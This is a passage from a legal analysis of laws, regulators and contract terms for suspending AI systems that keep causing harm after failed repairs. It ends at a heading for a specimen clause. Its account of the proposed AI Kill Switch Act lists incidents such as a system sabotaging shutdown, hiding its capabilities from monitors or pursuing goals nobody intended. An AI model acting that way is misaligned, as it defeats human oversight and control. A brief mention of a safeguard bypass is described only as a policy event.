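That is close to a rule on failed repair, but the agency decides whether mitigation is still possible, and a vendor can nearly always propose another round of retraining. OMB sets no deadline and no limit on the number of repair attempts.

The rules do not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, and small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular application after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary.

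The public cannot enforce the memorandum either, because OMB states that it creates no rights for them. One commenter on the 2024 version doubted that OMB had the power to order agencies to stop using non-compliant AI. OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act and other legal authority supported the requirement.

The core rules seem not to have changed in 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda up to 24 June 2026 shows no replacement for M-25-21, and a Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September still follows M-25-21's provisions on sharing AI code. A December 2025 memorandum on "unbiased" AI added requirements for vendors' contracts, and agencies had to update their policies by 11 March 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The executive order behind that memorandum makes vendors liable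 for some decommissioning costs.

How agencies apply the rules has changed more. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably does not need the additional risk management. M-25-21 might then not require the agency with the faulty hiring tool to discontinue it. That depends on how much the tool's output influences the hiring decision. A tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter who reads every application is easier to exclude from the additional risk management than one that decides which applications the recruiter sees.

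The Homeland Security directive goes further by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for waiving its own minimum practices should still apply, but they would not protect a prohibition found only in the directive.

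### Whether agencies had to suspend Grok

The dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much depends on OMB's wording. After users made sexualised images of women and children with Grok, *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, by Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that federal agencies had both the authority and an obligation to suspend it pending a full safety review.

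xAI said it had added safeguards, but independent tests indicated that Grok's website and app could still produce such images. Branch reasoned that if xAI had not fixed the system, its assurances were worthless, and if it had fixed it only partly, its standards were too low for public administration. Agencies must reassess a system when new evidence undermines their earlier approval. Suspension would be a routine precaution and would not require a finding that xAI had broken the law.

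Branch is right that an agency has the authority to give up a tool it no longer trusts, since nothing in M-25-21 prevents this. An obligation to do so is much harder to find, and Branch does not quote the wording that would create it. OMB attaches the duty to a particular high-impact use, not to a model or its maker. An employee who summarises a report with Grok is probably not making a high-impact use of it, even if the same model does serious harm elsewhere. The sentence about cases where mitigation is impossible also comes from a passage on high-impact AI, and the exclusion for national security systems would cover much of the military's use.

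OMB had also removed a provision that might have helped. Its 2024 list of AI uses presumed to affect people's rights included replicating a person's likeness without consent. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the 2025 list omits some earlier entries, and this is one of them. Even the old entry was about an agency's own use of AI, so it would not clearly have covered an agency that used Grok only for office work.

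The case for suspension would be stronger for an agency that relied on Grok in decisions about people. If its safeguards failed and nobody could correct them, the agency would have to stop using Grok for those decisions. Branch's broader argument, that government purchasing gives a product legitimacy, is a good policy reason for suspension but does not create a duty under the memorandum.

Agencies were still using Grok when Branch wrote, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that his department would add Grok to its networks. There appears to be no public report of an agency suspending Grok because of the images.

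### Private companies and the Federal Trade Commission

The federal order most relevant to private companies was based on a general consumer protection law. That law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against *unfair* practices, meaning those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In December 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters.

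According to the FTC, Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches, and these were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Employees followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had used poor-quality images in it and had not tracked how often it was wrong.

Rite Aid settled, and the order banned it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them. If it later used another automated system to identify or flag customers from biometric data, it would have to run a monitoring programme, answer complaints in writing, and discontinue the system if it could not control the potential risks to consumers.

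The duty to discontinue is a useful model for persistent harm because it depends on whether the company can control the risk, not on how many repairs it has tried. But it bound only Rite Aid, which had stopped using the technology in 2020, so the order set conditions for using it again and did not shut down a running system. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the duty may never have been tested in practice.

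The FTC's other orders to delete models usually concern the data used to build them. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about its facial recognition feature, to delete the models it had developed with their photographs. In 2022 it required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to delete algorithms derived from children's data collected without parental consent.

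Deletion is more final than suspension, but it addresses the unlawful use of data rather than the harm a model causes. A company can build a harmful model from lawful data, and it can replace a deleted model with an equally harmful one trained on lawful data.

The FTC could plausibly pursue the company that supplies the housing charity's chatbot if tenants kept losing their homes because the chatbot gave them wrong deadlines. It generally has no jurisdiction over genuine charities, so it would not be able to pursue the charity itself. Its willingness to act also varies with the administration. In December 2025 it set aside an order from the previous year against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the government told it in the AI Action Plan to review orders that burden AI innovation.

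### Regulators of cars and medical devices

American product regulators have older and more specific powers, some of which expressly cover failed repairs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls of vehicles with safety defects. The manufacturer must repair the defect, replace the car or refund its price less depreciation, so a recall need not take a car off the road. For a software fault, the repair is often a remote update, as it was when Waymo recalled its robotaxis in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses.

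If the manufacturer chooses to repair a car but doesn't do so adequately within a reasonable time, federal law requires it to replace the car or refund the owner. If the car isn't adequately repaired within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, that is initial evidence that the manufacturer took too long. None of the AI-specific laws discussed so far contains such a rule. NHTSA can also investigate whether a recall solved the problem and order specific further action. In April 2024 it opened such an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after crashes involving cars that had received a December 2023 recall update.

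This rule suits a car that someone has bought. It gives little protection when a company operates its own robotaxis, because the company would owe the refund to itself. A permit is a more direct way to control those cars.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend or revoke the permits it issues for testing and deploying driverless cars. In August 2023 it asked the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its active fleet while the DMV investigated several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. On 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been knocked into its path by another car. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

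The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, and said it would not approve an application until it was satisfied that Cruise had met the requirements. If the first remedy was inadequate, the cars would stay off the road. The permit put the burden of proof on the company, whereas under a recall NHTSA may have to show that a repair has failed. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

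The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that detects tumours in scans. Manufacturers carry out most device recalls voluntarily. If there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause death or serious harm to health, the FDA must order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell users to stop using it. After offering the manufacturer a hearing, the FDA can amend the order to require a recall.

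The FDA does not require a device to be taken off the market after a fixed number of repairs. In a voluntary recall, it checks whether the correction is working. It closes the recall only once all reasonable efforts have been made and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected. If the correction fails, the FDA can keep the recall open or use its compulsory powers. It can also withdraw a device's approval, or ban a device that presents an unreasonable and substantial risk that changing the labelling would not remove.

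A manufacturer generally needs new FDA clearance before returning a repaired device to hospitals if the repair, such as substantially retraining a faulty diagnostic tool, could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The exception is when the agency approved a plan for such changes beforehand. The charity's chatbot and the hiring tool have no equivalent regulator.

### State laws on the most powerful models

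California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI, to publish safety plans and report *critical safety incidents*. Under SB 53, developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Under the RAISE Act, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, they report to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

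Neither statute lets the authority that receives the report stop the model. California's legislature had earlier passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to state in advance when they would do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 later required transparency instead of those controls. New York's legislature first passed a ban on deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the text that replaced it in March 2026 largely follows California's reporting approach.

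The argument for reports is that governments first need reliable information about dangers that developers understand best. But a report leads to action only if its recipient can act, and Perez points out that neither state ensures that the recipient has the technical knowledge or legal authority to intervene. The laws also focus on catastrophic risks, so they would almost certainly not cover a model that gave thousands of tenants the wrong deadline.

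The state laws on companion chatbots deal with more ordinary harm. They require operators to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. None requires the operator to end a conversation. A failed California bill, the PAUSE Act, would have stopped the chatbot from responding after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator working for the operator reviewed the exchange and decided what to do.

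### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The US federal government can get a model withdrawn without a law written for stopping AI systems. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. After training a filter to block the demonstrated method, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The order was an export-control measure, so the same power would be of little use against a system that harms people in the United States but poses no national security risk.

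The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would create a dedicated power to stop AI systems. It would initially cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology and offer it to others. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions by rule. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a dangerous pattern of use and shut the system down.

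The Secretary could order such steps after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred outside testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
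- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

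A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Stopping a system before hearing the company's objections makes sense in an emergency, but the procedure leaves much to the Secretary's judgement, especially because "a goal that is not a goal intended" by the developer could describe many ordinary errors.

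*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred, although incidents of concealment or lost control can count even if nobody was injured.

The bill has two further gaps in dealing with persistent harm. Small injuries would count only if they added up to ten deaths or $100 million, or if another kind of incident applied, and the bill does not specify whether harm from many separate conversations is one occurrence. Perez notes that it also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming use. A company whose repair had failed would therefore not know what evidence would end the shutdown.

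Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. In a television interview in August, Lieu called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It had not become law when Perez wrote in October, and it will lapse if Congress does not enact it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

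### Vietnam, Korea and China

Several Asian governments already have powers of this kind. Their triggers differ greatly, and so does the importance they attach to a failed correction.

| Law | What allows an order | Who may give it | Role of a failed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | A serious incident | The competent state agency | None required before suspension or recall |
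| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | None |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | A breach found after an investigation | The Minister of Science and ICT | Ignoring an order to cease or correct can bring a fine |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023, Article 21 | A breach of the measures | The relevant regulators | Suspension follows if the provider refuses to correct, or if the case is serious |
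| China, measures on human-like AI of 2026, Article 30 | A breach of the measures | The relevant regulators | An order to stop the service follows on the same grounds |

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help correct it. The state agency can require suspension, recall or a new assessment "when necessary", without first giving the provider a chance to repair the system.

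The provider's duty has the same weakness as Article 20 of the EU AI Act, because the provider may choose another repair. The agency's power makes up for this only if the agency learns of the recurrence and decides to act. A broader transitional rule applies to systems already in use when the law took effect. For 12 months, or 18 in health care, education and finance, the authority can have a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

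Korea's emergency shutdown power has a much higher threshold. A government agency can request a shutdown only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The power might cover a chatbot that encourages suicide but not one that misstates eviction deadlines. Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency, because the head of every central agency holds it and no dedicated organisation supports its use.

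The newer Korean act, in force since January 2026, allows the minister, after an investigation, to order an operator to "cease or correct" a breach of its safety duties. Perez counts this as a stop requirement because a company might have to stop providing a system until it complied. But a company that had all the required plans and oversight could meet those duties while its system still caused harm. The government has also said that it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

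China's rules come closest to making suspension the next step after correction. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. If the provider breaks the rules, regulators can issue a warning, criticise it publicly or set a deadline for correction. They must order it to suspend the service if it *refuses* to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious.

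A provider that retrains its model five times without success has failed to fix the problem but has not refused to, so a regulator would have to rely on the seriousness of the case. The measures do not define seriousness, which gives the authorities a great deal of discretion. The measures also target illegal content, which may not include wrong legal advice.

The 2026 measures on human-like AI, in force since 15 July, apply similar steps to companion chatbots and related services. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. The measures also cover orderly shutdown, which most of the other laws leave out. Providers must set security requirements for ending a service and notify users before it closes.

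### The United Kingdom's court orders

The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, but its Online Safety Act 2023 can restrict some AI services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the act against social networks, search engines and other services that carry users' content. In serious cases, it can ask a court for one of two orders. A *service restriction order* requires businesses that support the service, such as payment companies and advertisers, to withdraw. An *access restriction order* requires internet providers or app stores to impede access to it.

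Ofcom must show the court that the provider is still failing to meet an enforceable duty. Normally the provider must also have disobeyed a formal decision, or be likely to disobey one, but Ofcom can go to court earlier if the risk of harm justifies it. To block access, Ofcom must also show that cutting off support would not be enough to prevent significant harm. The court can make interim orders in urgent cases.

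The requirement of a continuing failure suits persistent harm, but the failure must breach a duty under the act, which deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children. The act also covers only some chatbots. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that it applies to chatbots that let people share content with other users or that search several websites, and the housing charity's chatbot does neither. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, but those duties would still not cover inaccurate housing advice.

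Data protection law is broader. In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check its employees' attendance. The regulator did not need a court order to do this. It found that Serco had not shown that the scans were necessary and proportionate when staff could have used cards or fobs.

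### Injunctions

People harmed by a system can also ask a court for an *injunction*, an order to do something or stop doing it. The court can tailor the order to the system, for instance by forbidding a chatbot to answer questions about deadlines, and can punish a company that disobeys. Courts seldom stop a system. Perez counted 41 stops by courts among 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and 28 of the 41 rested on public law, which governs what the state may do.

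In 2018, an Arkansas judge stopped the state from using an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, because the state had not given proper public notice before adopting it. Officials then tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that too. The ruling protected the patients, but the judge did not decide whether the algorithm allocated care badly, so the state could have adopted it again by following the correct procedure.

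To get a preliminary injunction, which applies before trial, private claimants in US federal courts must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction serves the public interest. A tenant about to lose a home has a good argument on irreparable harm, but a rejected job applicant has a weaker one because courts usually find that money can make up for lost wages.

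To get an injunction, claimants must also face a real threat of future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not get an injunction against chokeholds unless he showed that police were likely to choke him again. A tenant who has already been evicted may therefore be able to claim damages but not get the chatbot stopped. Current tenants who rely on it, or an organisation that represents them, would be better placed to seek the injunction.

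A record of failed repairs helps such claimants if the company argues that it has fixed the system and the case is now pointless. Under *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a defendant that voluntarily stops its wrongful conduct must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. A provider whose chatbot has gone back to giving wrong deadlines after two repairs would find that hard to show.

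## Contract terms that cover harmful behaviour

A deployer can usually stop using a chatbot at any time. But without a suitable contract term, it may have to keep paying, and it may be unable to get the logs or recover the cost of a replacement. A contract can settle these matters before any harm occurs, along with questions that most of the laws above leave open, such as how many failed repairs a customer must accept. Standard AI supply agreements seldom do this.

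### What ordinary agreements allow

The 2025 versions of three widely used agreements show the terms suppliers usually offer. OpenAI's business terms let it suspend a customer if the law requires it, if there is a security risk or another credible risk of harm or liability, or if the customer seriously or repeatedly breaks OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's commercial terms allow suspension for an attack on its services, forbidden uses, legal prohibitions or the loss of a supplier it depends on. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and access to AI models, can also suspend customers that don't pay.

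All of these rights belong to the supplier. The customer has no matching right to pause its payments because the system is harming people. Some agreements let the customer leave without giving a reason. AWS customers can give notice and close their accounts, and Anthropic's terms let either party terminate for convenience. To terminate for the supplier's breach, the customer must normally show that the breach is material and that the supplier failed to fix it within a *cure period*, typically 30 days from written notice. The usual remedy for missed availability targets is a credit on the bill. AWS gives one if its model-hosting service, Bedrock, is available for less than 99.9% of a month.

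None of these protections would cover the harm done by the housing charity's chatbot. The chatbot is always online, so the provider owes no credit for downtime, and nobody has broken into it. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, but it warns there that models make mistakes. Anthropic disclaims any promise that outputs are accurate, and both companies make the customer responsible for checking them. They will defend customers against some copyright claims over outputs, but not against a claim from a tenant who lost a home by relying on an output. Giving a tenant the wrong deadline is therefore not a breach of contract, so the cure period never starts.

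The charity's position is weaker still if its provider built the chatbot on one of these companies' models, because the provider bought the model on these terms and will hesitate to promise the charity more than the model's maker promised it. If the charity pays a fixed annual fee, it may also owe the rest of that fee after it suspends the chatbot.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, published a draft contract clause on AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours, but used the definition of an incident from a federal information security law. Officials could raise other "operational concerns" only through a feedback channel, with no deadline for a response.

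### What a behavioural trigger needs

A customer can close this gap with a clause that lets it exercise its rights when the system behaves harmfully, even if the supplier has broken no other promise. The clause should define harm by its effect on people. If the charity's contract defined harm only as "an incorrect number of days", it would cover the first failure but not the later assurance that there was no hurry.

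Customers should be able to measure the harm themselves on the live system, because a supplier's test copy may have different settings. GSA's March draft gave the government this right. Agencies could run automated tests at any time with their own benchmarks, and the contractor had to supply the tools.

The draft also let the government keep its benchmarks secret. Secrecy stops a supplier from tuning the system to pass the test, but it makes a fault harder to find. A revised draft in June required the government to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the problem, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The charity could do something similar by giving the supplier the questions the chatbot got wrong and keeping the rest secret for the next test.

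Cure periods usually postpone the customer's remedies. If the charity had to wait 30 days before suspending the chatbot, a tenant with 14 days to respond to a notice could get a wrong answer and miss the deadline before the charity could act. The customer should therefore be able to restrict or suspend the system as soon as it notifies the supplier, and the cure period should delay only termination.

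The clause also has to limit the number of repairs. Otherwise, each recurrence can start a new cure period, and the customer may never be able to terminate the contract. Older laws offer some guidance on the number. California's lemon law presumes that a manufacturer has had enough chances after four attempts to repair the same defect in a new car, or after two if the defect is likely to cause death or serious injury. German sales law normally treats repair as having failed after the second unsuccessful attempt.

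A repair can also fail because the supplier replaces the underlying model. GSA's March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a successor model before switching off the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure, which combines notice of a change, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

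The customer will need the supplier's logs to find the people who received harmful answers, and will need help moving to a replacement. In the EU, the Data Act already gives customers of most cloud services a right to switch provider with at most two months' notice. It does not make the supplier pay for a switch caused by its failed repairs, so the parties have to agree in the contract who pays.

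### The US federal model

A US government rule can make a supplier pay for the removal of its own AI system. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, covers the *large language models* (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. Under section 4(b), each new contract must make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency terminates for the vendor's noncompliance "following a reasonable period to cure" (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not define decommissioning costs or the length of a reasonable period.

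The contract must also require the model to comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* means that the model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and admits uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means that the model is a nonpartisan tool whose developers do not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

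If a federal housing agency bought the charity's chatbot, repeatedly giving the wrong deadline could breach the first principle. The hiring tool that rejects people who have been ill would be much harder to cover, because neither principle forbids discrimination as such. The tool also may not be an LLM, and its output may contain nothing false about any applicant.

It is also unclear which breaches can lead to the charge. The order refers to noncompliance "with the contract", which could include missing an accuracy target unrelated to ideology. GSA read the rule more narrowly in its March draft, which made contractors liable only if an agency terminated the contract because they had not complied with the two principles.

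In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. The principles apply to every LLM an agency buys, however the agency uses it, except in national security systems. Agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, its technical documentation, resources for users and a channel for reporting bad outputs. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option to extend one. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

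M-26-04 does not mention decommissioning costs or a cure period. It tells agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate for default if a vendor "refuses to take corrective action". As under China's 2023 measures, a vendor that tries to repair the system and fails has not refused. An agency in that position would do better to rely on the order, under which the only test is whether the vendor complied by the end of the cure period. The agency should copy the order's wording into the contract, because an executive order directs agencies and does not by itself bind the vendor.

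### Criticism of the federal standard

Critics object that the standard is political. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a policy and education non-profit, called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning" in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). GSA's March draft gave critics further grounds, because its only example of an ideological dogma was "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A supplier that corrected a hiring tool's bias against disabled people might fear that an official would call the correction ideological. GSA removed the draft's example in June.

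BSA, a trade group for software companies, told GSA that contractors could not feasibly implement the principles. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, asked for a defined cure period and for assurance that ordinary, good-faith choices of training data would not count as breaches. Vague terms also undermine the cure period, because a supplier that cannot tell what counts as a breach cannot tell when it has cured one.

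Hickok (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and does too little to scrutinise existing contracts. Both criticisms can be right, because a vague standard lets an agency treat a disfavoured vendor harshly and accept a favoured vendor's word that it complies.

### GSA's clause in December 2026

GSA announced the final version of its clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the procurement law blog Inside Government Contracts. The clause is a *class deviation*, a departure from the normal purchasing regulations that stays in force until GSA withdraws or replaces it through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA had set no dates for the rulemaking.

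| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Until the contractor satisfactorily addresses performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap or cure period | Capped, and only if the contractor failed to remediate after written notice | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Standard for outputs | Commercial efforts to follow both principles | Development and monitoring in line with both principles | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; most of the neutrality wording is gone |

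The final right to suspend is stronger for the buyer because the government no longer needs to point to a performance issue. But the final wording quoted by Will omits the earlier version's simple condition for returning the system to use. A private customer should ask for both the stronger right and a return condition, so that it can stop the system quickly and the supplier knows what it must do to get the system back into use.

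On a $2 million order, the cap limits the supplier's share of decommissioning costs to $500,000. The cap makes the risk insurable, but the agency pays any costs above it. The contractor must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or weakens their safeguards. An agency could learn from such a report that an update had undone a repair.

The clause applies when the government buys a system that handles government data and has an LLM as a material feature. It overrides conflicting commercial terms, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency can therefore rely on its right to suspend even if the supplier's standard agreement doesn't grant one.

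Reactions were mixed. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah", which Will (2026) used as her title. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to pressure vendors, though less easily than before. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was uneasy that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the public cannot easily understand.

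For persistent harm, the federal model's procedure is worth copying, but its two principles are not. A private customer can use the same steps and replace the principles with a harm it can measure.

### Public model clauses

Other public bodies have published AI clauses that any buyer can adapt. The EU's *model contractual clauses* for AI procurement, updated in March 2025, have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. If a supplier has reason to think its system does not meet the clauses, it must correct the system immediately and inform the buyer. Neither this duty nor Article 20 of the EU AI Act limits the number of corrections. The clauses leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that copies only the AI clauses may be able to demand repairs but have no clear way to end the contract when they fail.

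Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes AI clauses to insert into a main contract. They cover matters such as human oversight, the seller's records and its disclosure of AI use. Here too, the buyer's rights after repeated failure come mostly from the main contract.

The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local American governments that the city of San José started in 2023, pairs its vendor agreement with a fact sheet in which the supplier describes the system's data, performance and known limits. If the supplier states an error rate in writing, the buyer has a figure to enforce when the system keeps causing harm.

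None of the three appears to give the buyer a right to end the contract after a stated number of failed repairs. A buyer could combine the EU's duty to correct with figures from a GovAI fact sheet, but would have to draft the right to end the contract itself.

### When the contract is silent

If a contract doesn't expressly let the customer terminate for harmful behaviour, the customer depends on general contract law. In England and the United States, that law usually allows termination only for a serious breach. English courts generally ask whether the breach deprives the customer of substantially the whole benefit of the contract. American courts also consider how likely the supplier is to cure the breach, so a record of failed repairs is useful evidence.

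The customer must first identify a promise that the supplier broke. English law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into a business's contract for services, but this duty covers how the supplier works, not whether the work succeeds. A supplier that made five careful but unsuccessful repairs might have met it. A customer that ends the contract on its own judgement may also owe damages if a court later finds that the breach was too minor to justify ending it.

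#### EU consumers and Article 14(4)

Consumers in the EU have a much clearer right under Directive (EU) 2019/770, which covers digital content and digital services, such as apps and online tools. If a service fails to meet the contract or what consumers can reasonably expect, the trader must normally have a chance to fix it, free of charge and within a reasonable time. Article 14(4)(c) lets the consumer claim a price reduction or end the contract if "a lack of conformity appears despite the trader's attempt" to fix it.

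On a literal reading, one failed repair is enough. The word "a" suggests that the later defect need not be the same as the first, so a trader could not get another chance to repair by replacing "thirty days" with "no hurry". The parallel directive on goods is less strict, because its recitals accept that a seller of complex or expensive goods may deserve another attempt. An AI company could argue for the same allowance, but the recitals to Directive 2019/770 give an earlier failed repair as an example of when a consumer may terminate immediately.

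A consumer who paid a price cannot terminate the contract over a minor defect, but the trader has to prove that the defect is minor. If a service is supplied continuously, the trader also has to prove that it conformed to the contract when the problem appeared.

The directive would protect a tenant who subscribed to an AI legal assistant for personal use, but it does not protect the charity or the employer, because neither is a consumer. Member states may extend the same rights to non-governmental organisations and small businesses, so a charity should check its national law.

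A provider can dispute that a wrong answer from an AI system is a lack of conformity, arguing that every chatbot makes mistakes and that reasonable consumers expect some. The consumer's reply is stronger after a repair, because few people would expect the same dangerous error once the provider had said it was fixed.

A general warning that answers may be wrong probably does not defeat the consumer's claim. The trader can supply a product that falls short of what consumers can reasonably expect only if it specifically tells the consumer which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. The EU's Court of Justice appears not to have ruled on how these rules apply to a chatbot's answers.

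#### American buyers and the failed remedy

Every US state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law, to govern sales of goods. Section 2-719 lets a seller make repair or replacement the buyer's only remedy. Under subsection (2), if circumstances cause that remedy to "fail of its essential purpose", the buyer regains the code's ordinary remedies, including damages. Courts commonly apply this when a seller cannot or will not repair a product within a reasonable time.

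The rule protects businesses as well as consumers. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1980), most of the promised functions of a company's new computer system never worked, despite the seller's long efforts. A federal appeals court held that the repair remedy had failed, but it still enforced a separate term that excluded *consequential damages*, which cover further losses such as lost profits. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), another appeals court allowed consequential damages because the seller of faulty laboratory software had failed so completely. A customer therefore can't assume that a failed repair removes every limit on the supplier's liability.

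AI services raise two difficulties. Article 2 covers goods. Many courts have treated packaged software as goods, but they are less willing to do so with software that the customer only reaches over the internet, such as the charity's chatbot. Subsection (2) also restores remedies only when the seller has broken a promise. If the contract supplied the chatbot "as is" and validly excluded every warranty of quality, there may be no breach to remedy.

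Section 2-609 of the code may help sooner. A party with reasonable grounds to doubt that the other will perform can make a written demand for adequate assurance. Until it receives this, it can suspend its own performance, such as future payments, if that is commercially reasonable. If no assurance arrives within a reasonable time of no more than 30 days, the party can treat the contract as broken. Many courts apply a similar rule outside sales of goods. The charity could ask its supplier for evidence that the next repair will last, and would have a better reason to withhold payment if the supplier sent only another promise.

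### A specimen clause

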